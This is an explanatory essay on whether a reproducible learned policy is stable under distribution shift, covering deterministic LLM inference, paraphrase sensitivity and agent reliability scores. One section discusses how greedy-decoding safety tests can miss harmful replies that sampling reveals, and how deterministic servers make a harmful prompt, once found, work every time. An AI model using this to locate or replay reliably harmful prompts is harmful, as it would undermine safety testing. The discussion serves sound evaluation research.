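# Does reproducibility of a learned policy imply stability under distribution shift?

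## What reproducibility and stability mean, and why one does not entail the other

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Driving controllers that turn camera images into steering angles, programs that pick moves in a video game, and language models that pick the next word of a reply all have policies. A learned policy is one that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Some policies return one action for each observation, while others assign a probability to every possible action and then draw one at random. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider definition of a policy as a map from states to probabilities over actions, which covers both kinds.

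People who rely on a learned policy want to know how it will behave in conditions that its training did not include. They might infer that a policy that gives the same answer every time is predictable and will therefore behave steadily when conditions change. Whether that inference holds depends on what "the same answer every time" and "steadily" mean, since each phrase covers several different properties.

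A training program sets a network's initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) at random and shuffles the examples. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a second run with the same seed repeats them. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), for instance, a new seed changed the initial weights, the start of the search over training settings and the order of the data, but not the division into training and test data.

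Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a policy receives in training and testing and those it receives in use, written $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$, where $X$ is the input and $Y$ the correct answer. The shift can occur without any new inputs. A draft ISO/IEC technical standard (2025) gives the example of a German speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used by a group that is 80% men. Suppose it transcribes 96% of the women's recordings correctly and 88% of the men's (invented figures). Its accuracy falls from 92% to 89.6%, although its output for each recording is unchanged.

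In reinforcement learning, a policy is trained by trial and reward to act repeatedly in an environment. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, trace distribution shifts in this setting to five components: the states in which episodes start, how a state becomes an observation, the mechanism that carries out the policy, how actions change the environment, and the reward. When they altered one component at a time in small grid worlds, the ranking of three standard learning algorithms depended on which component they changed. None of the earlier studies they mapped had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy's implementation. They conclude that good performance under one shift does not establish robustness under another, so anyone claiming robustness has to specify the change.

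Makers of safety-critical systems limit the changes they have to consider by declaring an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as daylight and dry roads. Distribution shift can still happen within this domain, because the mix of conditions can change while each condition stays inside the declared range, as the mix of voices did for the speech recogniser.

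### Four kinds of reproducibility

Researchers have not agreed on terms. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), replicability means that a different team obtains qualitatively similar results with its own code and possibly other data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses repeatability when a team reruns its own experiment and reproducibility when a different team reruns it. Those definitions concern research findings. For a policy, four narrower properties matter, which differ in what stays fixed and what varies.

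| Property | Held fixed | Varied | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output reproducibility | The trained policy and its input | The run | The output |
| Training reproducibility | Code, data and seed | The training run | The policy |
| Seed agreement | The training recipe | The seed | The chosen actions |
| Replicability | The source of the data and the internal randomness | The sample drawn from that source | The policy, with high probability |

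Output reproducibility is a property of a single frozen policy, meaning one whose weights no longer change. A policy that draws its actions at random lacks it by design, but a policy with no intended randomness can lack it too. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* that rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms, and that parallel processors do not always add in the same order. They distinguish bit-for-bit identity from what they call distributional reproducibility, where individual outputs differ but their frequencies stay the same.

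Training reproducibility is harder to achieve, because a small numerical difference early in training can grow over many updates. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) exposed deep-learning models to implementation-level randomness and found that performance often varied widely, with skewed distributions and outliers. Models with higher average accuracy could still vary considerably or have a tail of poor results.

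With seed agreement the seed changes on purpose. Hussing and colleagues measure something close to it. They take two independently trained policies, compute a distance $D$ between their action probabilities in the same state, and average over pairs of policies and over states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[D(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

The measure weights states by $\mu$, the distribution of states that policies trained in this way visit. States that no trained policy reaches have no weight, so a perfect score in the training environment gives no information about states that would arise only under a shift. Hussing and colleagues also point out that a policy that always outputs the same thing would score perfectly, so they pair the measure with a second requirement, such as high reward.

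*Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) uses "reproducibility" for applying the same method to the same data and "replicability" for applying it to newly drawn data. Formally, replicability is the probability that two runs on separately drawn data return the same result when they share their internal randomness. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), a learning agent's randomly chosen starting policy is internal randomness, while the chance events in its environment are external. Two runs therefore start from the same policy and meet different events, but they should still end with the same final policy, not just similar rewards.

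(There is a trap in the terminology here. Chase and colleagues also study a variant in which the two runs do not share their randomness, and the literature calls it global stability. Despite the name, it concerns whether training returns the same predictor, and has nothing to do with how that predictor handles altered inputs.)

Replicability protects against chance differences between samples from the same distribution, but not against a change in the distribution. Of the four properties, it may look closest to a guarantee about new conditions because it does involve a change of data.

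### Stability needs a target, a modifier and a tolerance

To call a policy stable leaves three blanks to fill in. The target is whatever should hold steady: an action, an accuracy, a rate of collisions. The modifier is whatever changes, along with the range over which it may change. The tolerance is the largest movement of the target that still counts as steady. If $T_0$ is the target under the original conditions and $T_m$ is the target when the modifier takes the value $m$, the policy is stable over a range $M$ when

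$$d(T_0, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in M,$$

where $d$ measures the difference and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. One bad value of $m$ is enough to break the property, however rarely it comes up.

Local stability fills the blanks with a single input. The target is the output on that input, the modifier is a small, specified change to the input, and the tolerance is zero or some stated amount. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give the usual form for a classifier $f$, which picks the class with the highest score. For an input $x$ and every altered input $x_0$,

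$$\|x_0 - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{argmax} f(x_0) = \operatorname{argmax} f(x).$$

So no change of size $\varepsilon$ or less alters the answer. For stability under shift, the target is a stated behaviour or level of performance, which must hold within a stated tolerance, and the modifier is a stated change in the input distribution. The speech recogniser's response to each recording stayed the same, but with a tolerance of two percentage points its accuracy was not stable under the new mix of speakers.

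The draft standard 24029-3 defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Under this definition, the output must not change at all, and someone must specify the perturbations. The draft uses a separate term, sensitivity, for outputs that may change within limits. It also lists robustness to distribution shift separately, as a measure of how well a model generalises to data from a statistically different distribution. Assessors must choose a pass threshold before they run the assessment. An earlier part of the same series, published by ISO/IEC (2023), treats stability as a matter of degree, the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. The draft's wording may still change, because ISO/IEC listed it as under development in June 2026, with voting closed.

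The choice of target affects what a stability result shows. A vehicle controller that always brakes, regardless of the camera input, meets the draft definition of stability under every perturbation and has all four kinds of reproducibility, but it is useless for driving. A safety claim about it would need a different target, such as the rate of rear-end collisions, which depends heavily on the traffic behind.

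### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Reproducibility is appealing partly because people use the word "unpredictable" for three different complaints. A system can vary between runs, giving different outputs for the same input. It can also be sensitive to small changes in its input. For example, a rule that acts on whether the sixth decimal of a temperature reading is odd or even is completely deterministic, but nobody with an ordinary thermometer could predict what it will do next. Finally, the tests people have run may give them no way to foresee how the system will behave under other conditions. This last sense is close to the one in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which describes predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety.

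Output reproducibility removes variation between runs. It does not reduce sensitivity, as the thermometer rule shows, or make behaviour predictable on inputs that have not been tried. People can also sometimes predict what matters despite variation between runs. For example, they can estimate how many heads ten thousand tosses of a fair coin will give, even though they cannot predict any single toss.

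### Two policies with the same training record

An example with two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows that reproducibility does not entail stability under shift. The policy takes one action if the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and another if it is negative. In training, $x_1$ is either +1 or −1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The first action is right when $x_1$ is +1, and the second is right when $x_1$ is −1. Policy A has the weights (0.9, 0.1) and policy B has (0.1, 0.9). In use, $x_2 = -x_1$.

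| Condition | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Right sign | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +1 | +1 | + | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Training | −1 | −1 | − | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| After the shift | +1 | −1 | + | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| After the shift | −1 | +1 | − | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Both policies make the correct decision on every training input, and their scores match, so comparing decision margins would not distinguish them either. With accuracy as the target and the reversal of $x_2$ as the modifier, A is stable at a tolerance of zero because it remains correct on every input after the shift, while B's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

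B is deterministic, so it has output reproducibility. Whether it has the other kinds depends on how it is trained. Suppose training reduces the squared difference between the score and the right sign. Since $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_1^2 = 1$, this squared error is $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$ on every training example. Its slope with respect to each weight is $2(w_1 + w_2 - 1)$. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope, so both weights move by equal amounts. Their sum goes to 1, and their difference keeps whatever value the seed gave it.

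With a step size of 0.25 and initial weights of (−0.4, 0.4), each slope is −2, so each weight rises by 0.5. The new weights are (0.1, 0.9), which is policy B, and training stops because the error is zero. A seed that starts the weights at (0.4, −0.4) leads to policy A. After the shift, the score is $(w_1 - w_2)x_1$, so success depends entirely on the difference between the weights, which training never changes.

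This recipe has training reproducibility, because the same seed and data give the same weights. It is also replicable with certainty. Every possible training example produces the same slopes, so a fresh sample from the same source leads to the same policy. Policies from different seeds choose the same action on every input that the training source can supply. B also has local stability around its training inputs, because a change of less than 1 in each feature moves the score by less than 1, which cannot flip the sign. The same bound holds for A, so checking local stability would not distinguish the two either. The shift moves $x_2$ by 2, which is outside the range this bound covers.

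A tester who compared the two seeds on reversed inputs would see them disagree every time, which is a useful warning. Agreement on those inputs, however, would not show that the policies were right. If the recipe always started $w_1$ below $w_2$, policies from all seeds would agree on the reversed inputs and all would be wrong. To detect this, the tester needs a reversed input with a known right answer, and a random sample may not include one. If one input in a hundred is reversed, a random sample of 100 contains none about 37% of the time.

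There is evidence that something similar happens in real networks, though features seldom coincide as neatly as in this example. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), researchers trained image models to judge whether objects were the same or different. All runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights, and only the batching of the training data varied with the seed. In two configurations, most of the five runs scored high on all three sets of unfamiliar images, but one run in one configuration and two in the other did substantially worse on all three. Repeating one of these poor runs with the same seed would have reproduced its poor results on the unfamiliar images.

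Le and Cao found a comparable gap for local stability. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed, and stopped each once it passed 99.4% accuracy, so that the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's answer, on 100 images per network. At one perturbation size, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Some of that spread may come from how easy each network is to analyse, because the verifier had only five minutes per image and failing to find a proof does not show instability. Still, networks with nearly identical accuracy differed widely in how often the verifier could prove them stable.

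The effect of the seed is not always large. *TableShift* repeated its experiments with different seeds on three datasets with five kinds of model, and the confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped between seeds in almost every case, on both familiar and shifted data. But this overlap does not show how far accuracy falls when the data shift, since it can fall by a similar amount for every seed.

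### A random policy that keeps its accuracy

Stability does not imply reproducibility either. Suppose a policy determines the sign of $x_1$, ignores $x_2$, and then reverses its choice with probability 0.05, independently each time. It is right with probability 0.95 on every input, so its expected accuracy is 95% under any distribution of those inputs, including the one in which $x_2$ is reversed.

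Two runs on the same input agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905.$$

Two runs match on all ten consecutive inputs only about 37% of the time. So this policy lacks output reproducibility, but its expected accuracy is stable under shift at a tolerance of zero. Policy B has output reproducibility but is not stable under shift.

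Policy A is still better than the random policy, because it is also unaffected by the shift and never errs, so the randomness is not a benefit. The random policy is also reproducible in the distributional sense that Joshi and colleagues describe, because its action probabilities are the same on every run. Its individual actions can differ between runs, but its accuracy under shift did not depend on their being the same.

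### Evidence, or a precondition

Entailment, then, is out in both directions. Two weaker claims survive, and they call for different support.

Reproducibility could still be evidence of stability if, among the policies people actually train, the more reproducible ones held up under shift more often than the rest. Policies A and B are equally reproducible and only one is stable, but they are a constructed example, so they don't show how common such pairs are. The answer might also differ between the four kinds of reproducibility. When policies trained from different seeds disagree on an unfamiliar input, we at least learn that the training data left the choice open, whereas we learn very little when a frozen policy gives the same output again.

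The other claim is that reproducibility is a precondition for showing stability, whether or not it implies stability. Hussing and colleagues argue along these lines that when training under identical conditions yields policies that behave differently, debugging and safety validation become unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be luck. A developer who adjusts the reward and then counts fewer collisions cannot tell whether the adjustment or luck made the difference. Even results that do repeat call for caution. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) observes that rerunning the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that the result may still be wrong.

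How strong this precondition is depends on what a developer does after testing. A developer who ships the exact policy they tested doesn't need training to be reproducible, because the test results apply to that policy, but one who retrains every month needs some assurance that last month's results still hold. Le and Cao consider the first strategy, choosing the seed with the best verified robustness, and object that it amounts to tuning on the test set. In their data, a network's rank on one half of the test images predicted its rank on the other half well for handwritten digits, but much less well for photographs of frost on Mars, where the correlation fell as low as 31%.

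A lack of output reproducibility seems to make stability slower to test, but not impossible. One trial shows what a deterministic policy does on a given input. For the random policy above, estimating the success rate on that input to within two percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 460 trials, which is feasible as long as the policy's probabilities don't change. Only cases in which researchers measured both reproducibility and stability can show whether any form of reproducibility is evidence of stability, or is needed to demonstrate it.

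## A language model made to give identical answers on every run

Engineers can make a language model's output reproducible without retraining the model. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigned. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

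Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even under greedy decoding, which has no random step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identified the cause of this variation and showed how to remove it.

### Why identical prompts get different replies

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, rounds after each addition and has to compute 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and repeats this twice more, so it ends at 1000. If it instead adds each half of the sum separately, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000 and 4 + 4 is 8. Together they make 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but Thinking Machines Lab still got 102 different totals when it added eight numbers,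 whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical to the last bit. The lab rejects the common explanation that a language model's replies vary because of parallel hardware. In that explanation, a graphics processor spreads a sum over many cores, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the total depends on that order. The lab says the calculations that generate text don't need to add numbers in the order they arrive.

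The number of requests a server handles at once does vary. Servers group requests that arrive together into a batch, and the routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, divide the work to suit the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial totals, which can change the rounding. The same prompt sent at a quiet hour and again at a busy one may therefore lead to sums that differ in their last digits.

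Slight differences in rounding usually don't change the output, because the most likely token stays the same. Joshi and colleagues illustrate an exception with a sentence about a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can make "butter" the more likely token, and the model then predicts every later token from a different text.

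Whether such a server has output reproducibility depends on what counts as its input. If an identical batch of requests arrived again, the server would return identical replies. But people who expect the same answer twice count only their own prompt as the input, not the other users' requests in the batch.

### The fix and its price

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that the order of addition for each request no longer depends on the batch size, a property it calls batch invariance. Only three operations needed the change, because the others involve no long sums. For matrix multiplication, the new kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder, because its sums grow with the text and are slow unless several cores share them. An ordinary kernel cuts the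 text into as many equal pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy, for example dividing 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so it divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

To test the result, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. With ordinary kernels, it got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout.

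(Queens is part of New York City, so the first split did not make any reply wrong. Variation of this kind is not always so harmless. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero.)

The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the default software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improvement to the attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, 61.5% above the default. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, across six measurements on Qwen3-8B that ranged from 24.4% to 46.0%. The average leaves out a third version of the attention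 software, which slowed down by about 45% to 55%. The two teams also timed different workloads, so better engineering may not explain the whole gap. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%.

Another approach is to make only some requests deterministic. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes a system called LLM-42 that generates text with fast kernels, verifies it, and redoes what fails the check. Its overhead grows with the share of requests that need determinism.

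Outputs can be reproducible at temperatures above zero. SGLang can accept a seed with each request and compute its random draws from that seed, so the same prompt and seed return the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may change the result. The guarantee is also limited to people who run their own servers. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that companies selling access to models over the internet offered no such guarantee, and that Anthropic warns in its documentation that outputs can differ at temperature zero.

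### What a replayable answer is good for

Before the fix, a developer trying to reproduce a particular reply to the Feynman prompt had at most about a 7.8% chance per attempt, which was the frequency of the most common reply. After the fix, the first attempt succeeds. The developer can rerun a faulty reply, inspect the calculations that led to it, and check whether a change to the model removes the fault. Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general default but accept that it is essential for this kind of replay and for regression tests, which check that an update has not broken something that used to work.

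It also makes comparisons between versions cleaner. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, ran four models twice at temperature zero on 6,596 versions of grade-school maths questions. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed from right to wrong or the reverse, which is roughly 80 to 150 changes with no difference in the model. They went about equally in both directions, so overall accuracy hardly moved. But a developer looking for the individual questions that an update broke would have to pick them out from among these accidental changes. With a deterministic server, every changed answer is due to the update. (The update may still have done no more than tip a near-tie, as the rounding did with eggs and butter.)

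Deterministic kernels also help when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. One program usually generates the replies and another computes the updates, and small numerical differences between them mean that the policy being updated differs slightly from the one that generated the replies. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when both programs produced identical numbers, but also with ordinary kernels and a standard statistical correction. LMSYS obtained identical curves from two separate training runs, so deterministic kernels can also help make training reproducible.

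### Rewording the question

Batch-invariant kernels change the order in which a server adds numbers, but not the model's weights. If the model answers a question one way and a paraphrase of it another way, these kernels will make each answer repeat exactly, but the two answers will still differ.

Faghih and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took questions from six standard tests and had a language model reword each one in several ways, such as reordering clauses or changing the tone. They discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original, and kept the rest only if two other language models and a program that compares meanings judged them equivalent. Human annotators agreed with this filter on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they checked. Each question had at least five wordings, and between 18 and 21 models answered every wording at temperature zero.

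| Test | Right on the original wording | Right on every wording | Right on at least one | Outcome depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
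| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Each figure is the median over the models, so the columns do not subtract exactly. Most models got most SimpleQA questions wrong however Faghih and colleagues phrased them, so the low figure for SimpleQA is not evidence of robustness.

Their servers were not batch-invariant, so some of this variation, though probably the smaller part, comes from rounding and would disappear on a deterministic server. At temperature zero, two runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test, while two different wordings differed in up to 16.4%. This comparison is approximate because the repeated runs used a separate sample of questions. In a more careful comparison at temperature 0.7, different wordings also disagreed more often than repeated samples of one wording in 11 of 12 combinations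 of model and test. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for repeated samples.

Rewording also lowered accuracy in other experiments. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about seven billion weights each lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on school science questions when the questions were paraphrased. *SPENCE* (2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries, at temperatures 0 and 1. Accuracy fell as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and the trend was the same at both temperatures. The paper attributes this to the original questions having leaked into the models' training data. If so, a paraphrase also takes the model away from what it was trained on.

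How stable a model looks under rewording depends on whether we measure its average accuracy or its answers to individual questions. When Faghih and colleagues compared smaller and larger models, average accuracy over all wordings was within 2.3 points of average accuracy on the original wording on every test. With a tolerance of three points, average accuracy was stable, even though the outcomes of many individual questions were not. The gap was 6.2 points in a smaller experiment on grade-school maths, which used different paraphrases. The average may be enough for someone choosing a model to answer thousands of varied questions, but it is less reassuring to a user who asks one question and acts on the answer.

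This limits what a noise-free comparison between model versions can show. When Faghih and colleagues switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its accuracy on the original MMLU questions rose by 6.2 points, but the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording fell by 4.4 points. A deterministic test using only the original wording would have shown only the improvement, and repeating the test would have given the same result.

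Greedy decoding can make a model more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another, with the rest on a single wrong answer. At temperature 1, its success rate differs by four percentage points between the two wordings. With greedy decoding (temperature zero), it is always right on the first and always wrong on the second. This illustrates a warning by Miller, quoted by Didenko and colleagues, that lowering the temperature may simply turn variation between repeated answers into variation between questions. The example does not show how often real changes in wording change which answer is most likely.

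### Failures that only sampling reveals

Joshi and colleagues direct their main objection at testing. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, they argue, and a greedy test examines just one of them. Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly sampled reply to some prompt is harmful. The probability of at least one harmful reply among $k$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

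With $q = 0.01$ and $k = 16$, this comes to about 15%. If the greedy reply to the same prompt is harmless, a greedy test detects no risk, and repeating the test on a deterministic server always gives the same result.

The formula is correct, but the evidence on the size of the effect is weaker. For seven models, Joshi and colleagues compare the share of attack prompts that produce a harmful greedy reply with the share that produce at least one harmful reply in eight samples. The share rises from 60% to 75% for Phi-2, an older small model, from 6% to 32% for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 3% to 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. They conclude that greedy tests hide more of the risk in stronger models. But they say the pattern appears "in our simulations" and call the values in a similar table on reasoning "simulated", so it seems safer to treat the numbers as an illustration than as measurements.

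The comparison sets eight sampled replies against one greedy reply. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 32% chance of at least one harmful reply in eight samples would correspond to about 4.7% per sample, since $1-(1-0.047)^8 \approx 0.32$, which is below the greedy figure of 6%. If the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, the average per sample is higher. The published figures therefore don't show whether a single sampled reply from this model is more likely to be harmful than its greedy reply.

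In a second, more direct test of robustness, Joshi and colleagues altered the questions in four language-understanding tasks by paraphrasing them, making small changes to words and grammar, and rewriting them to confuse the model. They then divided accuracy on the altered questions by accuracy on the originals, once for greedy answers and once for the majority answer among ten samples. For Claude, the ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with voting, and they report that voting also had the higher ratio for almost all of the 17 models. The gain comes from pooling ten samples instead of using one greedy answer. A developer can have it without giving up output reproducibility, because the vote would be perfectly reproducible with a fixed seed for each sample, as in SGLang.

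A developer might reply to the safety argument that a model deployed deterministically can only give its greedy answer. This is right for a prompt that someone has tested, because pressing "regenerate" returns the same text and users never see the harmful replies that sampling could have produced. Joshi and colleagues define risk relative to the decoding method, so by their definition a greedy test measures exactly the risk of a greedy deployment. Developers underestimate the risk when they test with greedy decoding and then deploy with sampling. This mismatch matters in practice because chat products typically sample.

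Identical answers make a test result reliable only for the prompts tested. A user who rewords a prompt gets a different fixed answer, possibly one that nobody has seen, and an attacker can keep rewording. Testers of a deterministic deployment should therefore vary the prompt. Faghih and colleagues compared five attempts spread over five wordings with five samples of one wording. Using five wordings raised the share of questions with at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the share with five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. The questions were factual and mathematical, so applying the result to harmful replies is a guess. Sampling may still be useful as a warning. If a harmful reply has a 10% probability on one prompt, some rewording may well make it the most likely reply, but these experiments did not test that.

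Determinism also makes a harmful reply easier to reproduce once someone has found a prompt that produces it. If a model samples its replies and a prompt produces a harmful one 1% of the time, most people who copy the prompt will need many attempts. Joshi and colleagues point out that on a deterministic server with the same setup, a prompt that has worked once works every time and for everyone. The developer can also replay the failure to confirm that a patch blocks that exact prompt, but needs new prompts to check that it blocks rewordings.

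## Fifteen language-model agents scored separately for consistency and robustness

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the steps the model chooses, such as searching the web or changing a booking. The program returns the result of each step to the model before it chooses the next, so a small early difference can change the rest of the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 agents the same tasks repeatedly, then gave them the tasks again under altered conditions. They scored consistency across the repeated runs separately from robustness to the altered conditions, so the scores can be compared to see whether the most consistent agents are also the most robust.

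OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, each a fixed set with known correct outcomes. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files or running code, and a program compares the agent's final answer with the correct one. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers, such as changing a flight, and succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

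Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. This setting removes random sampling but not variation from rounding and batching. Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults.

Rabanser and colleagues then changed the conditions in three separate experiments. In one, the language model GPT-4o rewrote every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another, a program made the agents' tools fail at random, with timeouts and server errors. In the third, they changed the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and a field called flight_number became flightNumber.

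### How the two scores work

Suppose there are $T$ tasks, and let $p_1$ be the share of runs that succeed on the first task, $p_2$ the share on the second, and so on. Outcome consistency is the average

$$C = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}.$$

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, $p$ is 0.8 and the task scores $(1.6-1)^2 = 0.36$. A three-to-two split scores 0.04. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures, so an agent that fails every run of every task counts as perfectly consistent. An agent whose success depended on a fair coin would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five tosses never split evenly and occasionally all land the same way.

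(Scores from the study's preprint are not comparable with these. Its formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so it effectively counted the share of unanimous tasks. Readers noticed the mistake, and the final version corrects it.)

Outcome consistency counts two runs that end in different wrong answers as the same outcome, so it is looser than output reproducibility in that respect. It is also stricter, because parts of the input can change between runs. GAIA agents browse the live web, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase a reply differently each time. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model itself varied.

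The study also compares the actions an agent takes on different runs, with separate scores for their mix and their order. Suppose an agent searches, reads, then books on one run, and reads, searches, then books on the next. The mix score is 1 because the actions are the same, and the order score is 1/3 because two of the three positions differ. All 15 agents scored higher on mix than on order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when".

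Robustness compares accuracy before and after a change in conditions:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

An agent that solves the same 50 of 100 tasks on every run, but only 25 of them after rewording, has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 0.5. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task, however the user words it, has a consistency of about 0.2 over five runs, but rewording does not lower its success rate. The way the scores are calculated does not tie one to the other, so any link between them must come from how the agents behave.

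The ratio depends only on how many tasks an agent solves before and after rewording. An agent that solved 50 of 100 tasks as originally worded and only the other 50 after rewording would have a robustness of 1, although rewording changed every outcome. Faghih and colleagues found a milder case, in which average accuracy held up while many individual answers changed.

### What the agents scored

The table gives results for three of the agents. The data come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results, and from its *Benchmark*, *Agent*, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2* pages.

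| Agent | Tasks | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.82 | 0.99 |

(The last two scores for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench follow from its averages over both benchmarks, so rounding may have shifted them by 0.01 or so.)

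From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, robustness to reworded instructions rose by 0.18 on GAIA and by about 0.12 on τ-bench. Outcome consistency, which measures how reliably a model repeats its own result, rose by only about 0.02 on each.

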